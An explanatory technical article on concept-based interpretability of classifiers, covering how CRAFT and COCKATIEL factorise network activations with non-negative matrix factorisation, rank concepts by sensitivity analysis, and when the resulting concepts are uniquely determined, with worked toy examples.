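# Explaining a trained classifier through concepts: non-negative matrix factorisation and sensitivity analysis

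## What is being explained, and where the method comes from

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or identify a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights learned from labelled examples. A network can be accurate, but reading its weights does not show how it reaches its answers. Concept-based explanation techniques describe a network's behaviour through a small number of recurring patterns, or concepts. One branch finds the concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an algorithm that breaks a table of non-negative numbers into a few additive parts, and then measures how much the classifier's output depends on each part. The two central methods in this branch are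 CRAFT, for images, and COCKATIEL, for text.

### A classifier in two parts

In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) explain a classifier that predicts whether a film review from the website IMDB is positive or negative. The classifier is based on RoBERTa, a language model trained on large amounts of general text, and was trained further for this task.

The network processes a review in layers. Each layer receives numbers from the one before it and produces new ones, and these are the layer's activations for that review. By the last hidden layer, the one just before the final map to class scores, the whole review has become a single list of p numbers, with p usually in the hundreds or thousands. The classifier head turns that list into one score per class, which a standard formula then converts into probabilities. Write h for everything up to and including the last hidden layer,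 and c for the head. Then

f(x) = c(h(x)), or f = c∘h for short.

Running n reviews through h and stacking the results gives a matrix A with one row per review and p columns, which the methods factorise. Because the network is cut so late, how h turns the words into those p numbers stays unexamined at this stage. But the late cut leaves only the small head between the activations and the output, so one can alter the activations, run the head again and measure the effect.

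### Where and what

The usual way to explain a single prediction is attribution, which gives every part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, an importance score. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. Some attribution methods compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, and others mask part of the input and record how the score changes. Both kinds of method show which parts of the input matter, but not what the classifier responds to in those parts.

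*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a standard image network, classified as a "shovel". The heatmap shows which regions mattered but doesn't explain the error. CRAFT traces the prediction to two concepts and locates each in the image: "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear while clearing snow from a driveway. The labels are the researchers' interpretation of the concepts, and the driveway explanation is a conjecture about the training images. Someone could check that conjecture by looking through the training photographs of shovels, whereas the heatmap offers no comparable conjecture to check.

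Word scores have the same gap. A high score on "boring" does not reveal whether the classifier has a separate pattern for dull films or just one pool of negative words. Jourdan and colleagues found an example of each. In the RoBERTa model three concepts dominated each class, and for negative reviews they named them "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". An LSTM, an older and simpler type of network, had only one important concept per class, which amounted to negative language or positive language in general. (They extracted 20 concepts from the RoBERTa model and 5 from the LSTM, so part of the contrast may come from that setting.)

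Attribution also works on one input at a time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat pictures, one with brighter ears on its heatmap than the other. The two maps do not show how much ears matter for the class "cat", and a person would have to go through many more by hand to find out. People can also read what they want into a heatmap. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cite an experiment in which people confidently drew contradictory conclusions from identical explanations.

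### Concepts as directions

In the factorisation methods, a concept is a direction in activation space, given by p numbers that fix the proportions in which the activations rise together when some pattern is present. Suppose the last hidden layer had only four numbers, and two concepts were (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 1). A review with activations (4, 3, 2, 1) is then exactly twice the first concept plus the second. Its concept coefficients, 2 and 1, measure how strongly each concept is present. Real activations don't decompose exactly, so the methods look for r concepts that can be combined to approximate the activations of all inputs. They collect the concepts as the columns of a matrix W and the coefficients as the rows of a matrix U, so that A ≈ UWᵀ.

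A concept that fits this definition may not mean anything to a person. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article on visualising image networks, describes several "floppy ear" detectors in one network that respond to slightly different degrees of droop and different surroundings. It warns that other learned patterns may have no name in any human language.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival definition, in which a concept is a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1. "Striped" is then a property of pictures, whether or not any network responds to it, and a direction is only one way to estimate that property from activations. This definition lets us ask whether a direction detects the property it is named after, which is awkward to ask if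 the concept is defined as the direction itself.

### From hand-picked concepts to factorised ones

The line of work starts with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the method of Kim and colleagues. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter for the class "zebra" gathers some pictures of striped things, perhaps 30, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets at some chosen layer, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept. The concept's influence on a zebra picture x is a directional derivative,

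S(x) = ∇c(h(x)) · v,

where c stands for the zebra score alone. This is the rate at which that score changes as the activations move a little way along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Since even a random set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and keep only the concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5. That protects against meaningless concepts but does nothing about missing ones. The user has to think of stripes first, and then find the pictures.

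Ghorbani and colleagues automated that step. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), cuts about 50 images of one class into segments at three levels of detail, resizes each segment and runs it through the network. It then clusters segments with similar activations, discards outliers and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. On an ImageNet classifier, ACE found that the players' jerseys, a concept a user might well not have thought to test, mattered more for "basketball" than the ball. The team looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. The method's weak point is its segments, because ACE assigns each one to a single cluster although a segment can show several things at once. The segmentation also runs independently of the network, so, as *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) argues, ACE explains image regions rather than internal concepts, and the cut-out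 pieces are probably unlike anything in the network's training.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, raised a different objection to ACE: it discards segments, and its clusters can't be mapped back to the classifier's prediction, so the amount of information lost is unknown. Their method, ICE, replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already applied NMF to activations, but only to one image at a time, and the resulting groups did not carry over to other images. ICE factorises the feature maps of many images of a class together. A feature map is the grid of activations that an image network produces, with one list of numbers per position. The directions found by the factorisation then stay fixed, and each new image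 gets its own coefficients on them. Multiplying the coefficients by the directions approximately rebuilds the activations, and the rest of the network can turn these into a prediction to compare with the original. ICE still measures a concept's importance with a TCAV-style derivative. If the part of the network after the feature maps is linear, that derivative is the same for every image, so each concept has one fixed weight.

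According to Fel and colleagues, ICE ties its concepts to a place in the image, so that grass at the top and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. This looks overstated, because every position in ICE contributes a row to the same matrix and shares the same directions, so two patches of grass should separate only if the network's activations for them differ. CRAFT's change is still useful. It takes random crops of the images, averages each crop's activations over all positions and factorises the averages, so each row of A represents one crop and carries no information about location. Crops need no artificial background, and they are more familiar to the network than ACE's cut-outs because modern training procedures often include cropped images. CRAFT picks its images by the class the network predicts rather than by the true label, so it includes images that the network wrongly assigns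 to the class. It can also factorise a hard-to-read concept again at an earlier layer, to split it into sub-concepts. It ranks concepts with Sobol indices instead of the derivative, which is noisy in large networks. These indices come from sensitivity analysis and measure how much of the output's variation involves each concept. *FACE* (2025) points out that the factorisation still fits only the activations, and nothing in it forces the predictions to stay the same.

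CRAFT dealt only with convolutional networks, a type built for images. Jourdan and colleagues, including two of CRAFT's developers, adapted the method to text in COCKATIEL. It uses whole reviews, or sentences of at least six words, instead of image crops, and leaves the factorisation and the Sobol ranking largely unchanged. To find the words behind a concept, COCKATIEL masks words or clauses and measures how far the concept's coefficient falls. This treats h as a black box, so there is no need to interpret attention, the mechanism by which models like RoBERTa combine information from different words. Researchers dispute whether attention explains anything. A person still has to name the concepts, and another person might name them differently. Jourdan and colleagues also did not test simulatability, meaning whether someone who has the explanations can predict the classifier's outputs on new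 inputs.

The automatic methods are more alike formally than this history suggests. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all approximate A by UWᵀ and then score the columns of W. ACE makes each row of U select exactly one concept, while ICE and CRAFT allow any non-negative mixture.

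### Training a model that explains itself

All these methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a finished classifier without changing it. The alternative is to train a classifier with the explanation built in. One such classifier for text is the rationale model. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) builds it from two networks trained together. A generator selects words from the input, and an encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. The training loss adds two penalties to the prediction error, one for the number of selected words and one for breaks between them, so the generator tends to select a few short phrases. For a beer review that gives five stars for appearance, the rationale should be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Later work calls this model RNP.

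RNP makes one overall selection per prediction, but beer reviewers usually weigh several aspects. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) therefore introduces ConRAT, which selects several fixed-length snippets, determines which to count as present, and adds up their weighted contributions to make the prediction. Two further penalties push the snippets to cover different words and topics. The model learns only from the overall rating, without labels for aspects such as aroma and taste. A concept in ConRAT is a stretch of text, while in COCKATIEL it is a direction in activation space that many stretches of text can share.

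Rationale models are attractive because the predictor receives only the selected text, so the explanation cannot include words the predictor never used. The reasons can still be poor, since Antognini and Faltings concede that nothing prevents ConRAT from picking up spurious correlations. The generator that selects the words is also a network that needs explaining. Jourdan and colleagues raise the more practical objection that a rationale model is a new model, so it explains its own predictions rather than those of a classifier already in use. Most designs also rest on older architectures that predict less accurately.

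The two approaches can be combined. Zhang and colleagues suggest that where exact explanations matter, a user could discard the original network's final layers and classify from the reconstruction instead. The explanation then fits the classifier completely, because the approximation is now the classifier. With 30 or more concepts, this change reduced accuracy by 2–5%.

### The procedure and its checks

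For a classifier that stays as it is, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the classifier into h and c at the last hidden layer, and make sure that the activations there are never negative.
2. Collect inputs that the classifier assigns to the class of interest, cut them into excerpts (sentences, clauses or image crops) and compute A.
3. Choose the number of concepts r and factorise A into U and W.
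4. Disturb the concept coefficients at random, and rank the concepts by how much of the variation in the class score involves each one.
5. Trace the important concepts back to words or image regions, and try to name them.

The result needs three checks. The first is whether the classifier's predictions stay the same when UWᵀ replaces A. Importance scores describe the prediction that the head computes from the reconstruction, and Kůr and colleagues warn that this may differ from the original f(x). The second is faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation reflects what the classifier uses. Jourdan and colleagues ask that everything in an explanation play a causal role in the model's behaviour, and a bad ranking can fail this test even when the reconstruction preserves every prediction. The third is whether the concepts make sense to people, since a direction can strongly affect the output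 without resembling anything people can name.

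## Preparing the classifier and the inputs

NMF returns concepts for any matrix without negative entries, even an unsuitable one. The quality of the concepts therefore depends heavily on which layer the activations in A come from, what keeps them non-negative, and which pieces of which inputs produced them.

### Choosing the layer

A deep network can be cut at many layers. ACE, ICE and CRAFT all took their activations from a late layer, but their developers gave no measurements or theory for this choice. Fel and colleagues tested it in their 2023 comparison of the three methods. They cut ResNet50 after each of four successive blocks of layers and extracted concepts at each cut, using NMF and two other factorisation methods on ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images per class. They measured how closely the concepts rebuilt the activations, how many concepts an image needed, whether different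 subsets of images gave the same concepts, and whether the rebuilt activations resembled real ones. Overall, the results tended to be best at the last block.

They also tried eight ways of scoring the importance of a concept at each cut. If a score is right, removing the top-scoring concepts should make the class score fall quickly, and adding them first should make it rise quickly. On average, the scores did better on these tests at cuts nearer the end of the network. This is probably partly because only a linear map follows ResNet50's last hidden layer, so each concept has a fixed weight there. After an earlier cut, the effect of one concept can depend on which others are present.

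These results are a good reason to expect faithful importance scores at the last hidden layer. They are a weaker reason to think the concepts there are the most informative, because none of the measurements would reveal a concept that combines several things. Combining things might even improve some of the measurements, since a few directions can reconstruct activations more easily when the activations are similar.

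Distinct concepts may be lumped together near the output. A classifier has to arrange its activations so that the last linear map can separate the classes. Researchers commonly assume that the activations of inputs from the same class therefore draw together as they approach the output, an effect known as neural collapse. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues warn that different concepts blend along the way, which is why their method can split a blended concept again at an earlier layer. A sentiment classifier may merge concepts even more than an image network with a thousand classes, because it needs to make only one distinction. Nothing in its training requires it to keep complaints about the acting apart from complaints about the plot. COCKATIEL found three separate concepts for negative reviews in RoBERTa, which suggests that the merging there is not complete. If a single concept dominates every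 class, though, it is worth repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer before concluding that the classifier is crude.

For text, the case for splitting the classifier at the last hidden layer rests mostly on an analogy with images. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of extracting concepts from text classifiers. It splits them at the last hidden layer because of the ResNet50 results, and lists as a limitation that language models may behave differently from vision models.

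The last hidden layer is also harder to identify in text models. A transformer, the type of network behind RoBERTa, produces a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Many transformer classifiers put a marker token at the start of the text and pass only that token's final activations to the head. In *Interpreto*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) recommend factorising this token's activations, which gives one row per text. (Interpreto is their open-source library for explaining language models in the format of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.) However, RoBERTa's head contains its own hidden layer, and COCKATIEL cuts the model at that layer, slightly later. Cutting before the head leaves this layer inside c, so the class score is no longer a plain weighted sum of the activations.

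A model that generates text has no separate classifier head. In the *ConSim* experiments, Poché and colleagues turned one such model, Llama-3-8B, into a classifier by prompting it and looking only at the next token. They used the final map from activations to token scores, restricted to the class names, as c, and everything before it as h.

### Keeping the activations non-negative

If U and W have no negative entries, neither does UWᵀ. An input with activations (2, −1) can at best become (2, 0), whatever the concepts are, and the −1 is lost. The simplest safeguard is a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone:

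ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

ResNet50 applies a ReLU at the end of each block, and averages of non-negative numbers are also non-negative, so CRAFT can factorise its activations as they are. The LSTM that Jourdan and colleagues trained on film reviews has a head consisting of a linear map, a ReLU and a second linear map. Cutting the network right after this ReLU also gives non-negative activations, which a ReLU elsewhere in the network would not guarantee.

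The standard RoBERTa head uses a different function, tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Jourdan and colleagues therefore added a ReLU after the head's first layer and fine-tuned the models (continued training them on the task). They report two epochs (passes through the training data) for the film reviews and ten for a set of beer reviews. For *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues similarly added a ReLU to DistilBERT and T5, two other language models, and fine-tuned these "positive" versions. They did not apply NMF to the unmodified DistilBERT, T5 or Llama.

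Adding the ReLU without further training can change the predictions badly. Suppose the head adds two activations and predicts "positive" when the sum is above zero. An input with activations (2, −3) scores −1. With a ReLU in between, the activations become (2, 0) and the score becomes 2, so the prediction changes to "positive". Fine-tuning lets the weights adapt to the loss of negative activations.

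COCKATIEL can explain a classifier without training a new one and without any loss of accuracy only if the classifier's activations at the cut are already non-negative. This limits one of the main advantages that Jourdan and colleagues claim for the method. Adding a ReLU to an existing RoBERTa classifier and fine-tuning it produces a second classifier, and the concepts explain the second one. Jourdan and colleagues object to rationale models on the same ground, although their own change is much smaller, since the architecture stays almost the same and training starts from existing weights.

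The modified classifier for beer reviews reached 95.2% accuracy, but a modified classifier can be as accurate as the original and still rely on different patterns. Anyone who takes this route should either deploy the modified classifier or run both on held-out inputs and report how often they disagree. Close agreement would make it plausible, though not certain, that the concepts also apply to the original.

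Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan published in 2010, avoids the change to the classifier. Like NMF, it minimises the squared differences between A and UWᵀ, but it requires only U ≥ 0, so the entries of W can have either sign. A concept can then raise some activations and lower others, while its coefficient still measures how much of it is present. If one concept is (2, −1), a review with activations (4, −2) has a coefficient of 2 on it. A review with activations (−2, 1) has the opposite pattern and needs a separate concept, because coefficients cannot be negative.

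In Semi-NMF, however, concepts can cancel each other out. For example, the concepts (2, −1) and (−2, 1) can both have a coefficient of 5, and their contributions then sum to zero. A large coefficient is therefore weaker evidence that the pattern is visible in the activations than it is in NMF, where no values are negative and a concept with a large coefficient always shows in the reconstruction.

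*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used Semi-NMF to replicate *ConSim* with ready-made classifiers from Hugging Face, whose activations can be negative. Semi-NMF ranked above giving no explanation, as NMF had in *ConSim*. The replication also changed the classifiers and some of the datasets, so the two studies don't show whether Semi-NMF's concepts are as useful as NMF's.

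*ConSim* recommends two other methods for signed activations, independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse autoencoders. ICA looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild the activations from only a few concepts at a time. Poché and colleagues consider ICA the simplest to apply and sparse autoencoders fragile and hard to implement.

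Switching between these methods takes one line of code. Interpreto's *Optimization-based Dictionary Learning* page lists NMF, Semi-NMF and Convex NMF, all of which call Overcomplete, a library by Thomas Fel, one of CRAFT's developers. Convex NMF builds each concept as a weighted average of real activations, so it also accepts negative values. The NMF option has a force_relu setting, off by default, that sets negative activations to zero before the factorisation. This lets NMF run on any classifier, but a head that relies on the negative values may give different predictions from the reconstruction. Semi-NMF looks like the better default for a transformer that can't be modified.

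### Selecting the inputs

COCKATIEL selects texts by their predicted class rather than their true labels, and CRAFT selects images the same way. Fel and colleagues explain in *CRAFT* that the aim is to understand the model rather than how people labelled the data. Using only correctly classified images could hide the model's biases and failures.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 film reviews are negative, and that the classifier predicts "negative" for 480, of which 30 are actually positive. Selecting reviews by label instead of by prediction drops those 30 and adds 50 negative reviews that the classifier classified as positive. The activations of those 50 don't help explain why it predicts "negative".

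Mistakes can be the most revealing inputs. Fel and colleagues found that a network had classified an orange as a lemon, apparently because its peel had a similar texture, and had done the same with a cathedral roof shaped like a lemon wedge. But if the classifier is accurate, mistakes make up only a small part of A. The 30 in the example are about 6% of the rows, so they have little influence on the factorisation and may not get a concept of their own. It helps to list them and check their coefficients afterwards.

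Users can easily select inputs by label without noticing. In the instructions for craft-xai, their package for running CRAFT in PyTorch or TensorFlow, Fel and colleagues ask for images "from a class you want to explain", preferably at least 500. ImageNet comes sorted by label, so a user who loads the "shovel" folder will miss the astronaut. Running the classifier first and filtering by its output avoids this problem. For text, Interpreto's *classification demonstration* stores the predicted class with the activations.

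The class numbers also need checking. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user debugging an emotion classifier with Interpreto finds that the concepts for "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated, and traces this to two data sources that number the classes differently. The same mismatch would cause errors when selecting inputs by predicted class.

One can also skip the selection and factorise all classes together, as Poché and colleagues did for *ConSim*. A single set of concepts lets one compare classes, because the same concept can count for one class and against another. But some of the concepts may mostly restate the classes. *ConSim* includes a classifier that assigns short biographies to ten professions. One of its NMF concepts responded most strongly to "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", and another to "nurses", "nurse" and "nursing". These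 concepts confirm that the classifier picks up the names of professions, but they don't help much to explain how it distinguishes biographies that don't mention them. Factorising one class at a time leaves more room for differences within the class. Interpreto supports both options.

### Cutting the inputs into excerpts

A whole film review usually contains several judgements, and a whole photograph several objects. If each row of A mixes many things, they are harder to separate by factorisation. Jourdan and colleagues want excerpts that are long enough to express an idea but short enough to contain only one. They used whole texts and sentences of at least six words, and they also consider clauses but report no results for them. They think single words and pairs of words are too short, because their meaning is too unfocused to explain anything. They set the six-word minimum because the beer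 reviews contain many very short sentences with simple descriptions.

This invented review shows how much the concepts can depend on how the text is cut into excerpts: "The plot drags for two hours, but the photography is beautiful. Nobody in the cast seems awake. Avoid." The last column lists concepts that could emerge if many other reviews contained similar excerpts.

| Cut | Rows that the review adds to A | Possible concepts |
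|---|---|---|
| Whole text | The full review | A bad film with some merits |
| Sentences of at least six words | "The plot drags for two hours, but the photography is beautiful."<br>"Nobody in the cast seems awake." | Mixed verdicts; lifeless acting |
| Clauses | "The plot drags for two hours"<br>"but the photography is beautiful"<br>"Nobody in the cast seems awake"<br>"Avoid" | Slow plots; praise for the camerawork; lifeless acting; blunt warnings |

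The sentence cut drops "Avoid", which may determine the prediction. The clause cut keeps it but places the praise for the photography among the excerpts for the negative class, because COCKATIEL selects reviews by the prediction for the whole text. If enough reviews contain such praise, it can form a concept there. When a concept of praise appears under "negative", the first thing to check is how the classifier labels the excerpts on their own. If it classifies them as positive, the concept is a by-product of the cut.

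Short excerpts also differ from the full reviews that the classifier was trained on, so it may produce unusual activations for a five-word clause. A sentence such as "It never recovers" also loses its meaning without the one before it. To keep the context, one could run the whole review through the network and then average the activations over each sentence, as Interpreto's *model wrapping* page describes. But if the head takes only the marker token's activations, the other tokens' last-layer activations don't affect the class score, so concepts built from them could not be ranked by their effect on the output.

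Jourdan and colleagues chose their excerpts by trial and say the best choice may depend on the number of concepts and the model. For *ConSim*, some datasets were too small for the factorisation to give satisfying results, so Poché and colleagues split the texts at punctuation marks and added the pieces to the originals. This adds rows to the matrix, but it mixes whole texts with fragments and gives more weight to texts with more punctuation.

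For images, the inputs can be either ACE's segments or CRAFT's random crops. ACE fills the frame around each segment with a baseline value, such as a uniform grey. A segment shows an object without its surroundings, but the network also responds to the filling, and this response can become part of the concept. Crops need no filling, but if the network was not trained on crops, they may differ from its training images as much as filled segments do. They also cut through objects and include some of the background, so a crop of a chainsaw may contain part of a tree.

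Crop size matters in much the same way as the length of a text excerpt. The example code for craft-xai uses crops 64 pixels wide, which cover about a twelfth of the area of a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for ImageNet networks. Enlarging such a crop to the full input size magnifies it 3.5 times. Small crops therefore tend to bring out textures and parts of objects, while larger ones tend to bring out whole objects and scenes.

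craft-xai leaves less of this work to the user than Interpreto does. The user splits the network into two functions and sets the crop size and the number of concepts, and craft-xai does the cropping, factorisation and ranking. Interpreto can cut a Hugging Face language model at any layer, but it does not yet reproduce COCKATIEL from start to finish, and its *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs* page, for version 0.4.20, lists COCKATIEL among the methods to come. Interpreto ranks concepts by gradients, and its Sobol method scores pieces of the input text, not concepts.

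## Factorising the activations into concepts

NMF finds its r concepts by a calculation simple enough to follow by hand on a small example. The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that different sets of concepts can fit the same activations equally well.

### The objective

CRAFT and COCKATIEL solve the same problem:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² over all U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

The expression ‖·‖² means that one squares every entry of a matrix and adds up the results, so the objective is half the total squared difference between the activations and the reconstruction. (The ½ only makes the derivatives tidier.)

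| Matrix | Size | A row holds | A column holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n × p | the activations of one excerpt | one activation across all excerpts |
| U | n × r | the concept coefficients of one excerpt | one concept's coefficients across all excerpts |
| W | p × r | one activation's share in each concept | one concept |

With 10,000 excerpts, 768 activations and 20 concepts, A contains 7.68 million numbers, while U and W together contain about 215,000. A reconstruction from so few numbers can be good only if the activations follow a small number of recurring patterns.

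NMF's concepts cannot cancel each other out, so any concept that raises an activation that is zero for an excerpt worsens the fit. As Fel and colleagues note in *CRAFT*, this encourages zeros in both matrices, so that each excerpt contains few concepts and each concept involves few activations.

For the example, suppose the last hidden layer has only three activations. One concept, (2, 1, 0), stands for complaints about a slow plot, and another, (0, 1, 3), for praise of the camerawork. Four excerpts contain them in different amounts:

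| Excerpt | Slow plot | Camerawork | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about the plot | 1 | 0 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Praises the camerawork | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 3) |
| Does both | 1 | 1 | (2, 2, 3) |
| Does both, but dwells on the plot | 2 | 1 | (4, 3, 3) |

NMF gets only the last column and the number r = 2, and has to work out the rest.

### The alternating algorithm

Finding the best U and W together is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every case. The problem is difficult because the objective is not convex. A convex function has a single valley, so going downhill always leads to the minimum. The objective is not convex even when A is just the number 1. Both u = 2, w = ½ and u = ½, w = 2 fit A perfectly, but halfway between them, at u = w = 1.25, the product is about 1.56, so the error rises and then falls between the two solutions.

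If one of the two matrices stays fixed, though, the problem is convex in the other. The standard algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Choose r and some starting values for W.
2. Keep W fixed and find the non-negative coefficients that best fit each row of A. The rows don't affect each other, so this is n small problems.
3. Keep U fixed and find the non-negative entries of W that best fit each column of A, which is p small problems.
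4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error hardly falls any more.

If the starting concepts for the four excerpts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), step 2 copies the outer two activations into the coefficients, which become (2, 0), (0, 3), (2, 3) and (4, 3). The reconstruction sets the middle activation to zero for every excerpt, which gives a squared error of 15 out of a total of 66. The middle column of activations, (1, 1, 2, 3), is exactly half the first column of coefficients plus a third of the second. Step 3 therefore changes the concepts to (1, ½, 0) and (0, ⅓, 1), and the error drops to zero. Real activations need many more rounds and never fit exactly.

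The algorithm found the slow-plot concept at half its original size and the camerawork concept at a third. This is not an error, because halving a concept and doubling its coefficients leaves UWᵀ unchanged. However, coefficients of different concepts are comparable only after all concepts are scaled to the same length. Jourdan and colleagues avoid the comparison by treating each concept separately and counting it as present in the 10% of excerpts where its coefficient is highest. This rule marks 10% of the excerpts whether the concept occurs in 2% of them or in 60%.

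Neither step can increase the error, so the algorithm eventually settles at a point that depends on where it started. Fel and colleagues describe this point as a local minimum, meaning that small changes to U and W don't reduce the error, although a quite different pair of matrices might fit better.

### Coefficients for a new input

Once W exists, a new input needs no new factorisation. One computes its activations a and solves

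minimise ½‖a − uWᵀ‖² over all u ≥ 0,

which is step 2 of the algorithm for a single row. The name for this is non-negative least squares. CRAFT uses it to get from crops to whole images: the crops supply the concepts, and a full photograph then receives its own coefficients on them.

Suppose a new excerpt has activations (5, 0, 0). Ordinary least squares would give it 2.04 of the slow-plot concept and −0.20 of the camerawork concept, and the reconstruction would contain an activation of −0.61, which a ReLU cannot produce. Non-negative least squares sets the camerawork coefficient to zero. The best slow-plot coefficient is then 2, which gives the reconstruction (4, 2, 0). The squared error is slightly higher, at 5 instead of 4.59, but the description no longer contains a negative amount of a concept or an impossible activation.

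Even so, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the excerpt's squared size, which is 25. The coefficients (2, 0) don't show this, since an excerpt whose complaint about the plot was simply twice as strong as usual would have the same ones. Non-negative least squares returns coefficients for any input, even one containing something that none of the concepts cover, so it's worth storing the error with the coefficients. If an input fits much worse than the rows of A did, these concepts probably give an incomplete explanation of it.

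The coefficients also depend on whether one fits the concepts together or one at a time. To trace a concept back to words, Jourdan and colleagues give a formula that fits that concept and ignores the others. For the excerpt with activations (2, 2, 3), this gives coefficients of 1.2 and 1.1, where the joint fit gives 1 and 1. Both concepts raise the middle activation, and fitting each one alone attributes all of it to that concept. The effect is small here because the concepts overlap little, but it grows as they overlap more.

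### When several sets of concepts fit equally well

If we remove the two excerpts that contain only one concept, the rows (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3) remain. The original concepts still fit them perfectly. But W can also consist of the two rows themselves, with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the error is again zero. Many pairs in between work too, such as (6, 4, 3) and (2, 3, 6).

The alternating algorithm's result depends on its starting values. It finds the slow-plot and camerawork concepts again when it starts from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If it starts from the two rows, it stops immediately because the error is already zero.

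The choice can change the explanation a good deal. Suppose the head computes the score for "negative" by subtracting the last activation from the first. One unit of the slow-plot concept then adds 2 to the score, and one unit of the camerawork concept takes away 3. These are strong and easily understood effects. With the rows as concepts, one concept takes away 1 and the other adds 1, and a person looking at the excerpts would probably call both of them "mixed verdict". Yet the two reconstructions are identical, so the head gives the same predictions for both, and no comparison of predictions can tell which set of concepts is better. (*FACE*'s altered objective, which rewards reconstructions that preserve the predictions, cannot separate them either.)

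With all four excerpts, only one factorisation fits exactly, apart from the order and size of the concepts. To fit exactly, each concept has to be a combination of the original two, a times (2, 1, 0) plus b times (0, 1, 3), which equals (2a, a + b, 3b). Neither a nor b can be negative, because then one of the activations would be negative too. Each concept is therefore one of the original two, up to size, or a mixture of them. Both originals have to be included, because if one were missing, no mixture of the concepts could reproduce an excerpt that contains only that original.

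The factorisation is unique here because the data contain a pure excerpt for each concept and each concept leaves at zero some activation that the other raises. Pure excerpts alone are not enough, because if both concepts raised all three activations, more extreme concepts would also fit the data. With three or more concepts, mixed excerpts can sometimes make the factorisation unique if there are enough different mixtures, but pure excerpts help most directly. This is another reason to use short excerpts, since adding thousands of whole reviews may only add more mixtures.

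Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat this kind of ambiguity in general. They regard concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and ask when the activations determine the concepts. In one example, a feature takes the values u and v equally often. In the first explanation, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three and v otherwise, while concept b occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. In the second, concepts c and d are equally common, and c always produces u while d always produces v. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. But for an input with the value v, a and b are equally likely under the first explanation, while d is certain under the second.

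Their main theorem compares two sets of redescriptions of the concepts. The first contains every redescription consistent with the assumptions about how concepts occur, and the second contains every redescription consistent with the assumptions about how concepts produce activations. If the two sets share only harmless redescriptions, such as changes of order and scale, the data determine the concepts. The same reasoning applies to the toy matrix, where a redescription has to keep both the coefficients and the concepts non-negative. Only harmless redescriptions do this for the four excerpts, but many others also do it for the two mixed excerpts.

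Squires and Ravikumar apply the theorem to other methods, and the results show what kinds of assumptions would be enough to determine the concepts. In sparse dictionary learning, where each input contains at most s concepts, the data determine the concepts up to order and scale if every set of 2s concept directions is linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. For inputs with up to three concepts, this must hold for every set of six. For ICA, it is enough that the concepts are statistically independent and at most one follows a normal distribution. Both results assume unlimited data and a model that fits exactly. Independence also seems a strong assumption within one class of film reviews, since people who find a film slow probably often find the acting dull too.

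### Other ways to factorise

In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues write four methods as the same minimisation under different constraints. K-means, the clustering algorithm ACE uses, requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to have length one and be perpendicular to each other, but allows negative numbers everywhere. NMF forbids negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder limits how many coefficients per row can be nonzero.

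For the first three, they report the following scores at ResNet50's last hidden layer. Lower is better in every column except the share of zeros.

| Method | Relative error | Zeros in U | Instability | Distance between distributions | Distance to nearest real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

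Fel and colleagues describe the figures for zeros as shares of non-zero coefficients, but K-means' 0.95 makes sense only as a share of zeros. Instability measures how much the concepts change when they come from different subsets of the images. The next column compares the rebuilt activations as a whole with the real ones, and the last measures how far each rebuilt row is from the closest real one.

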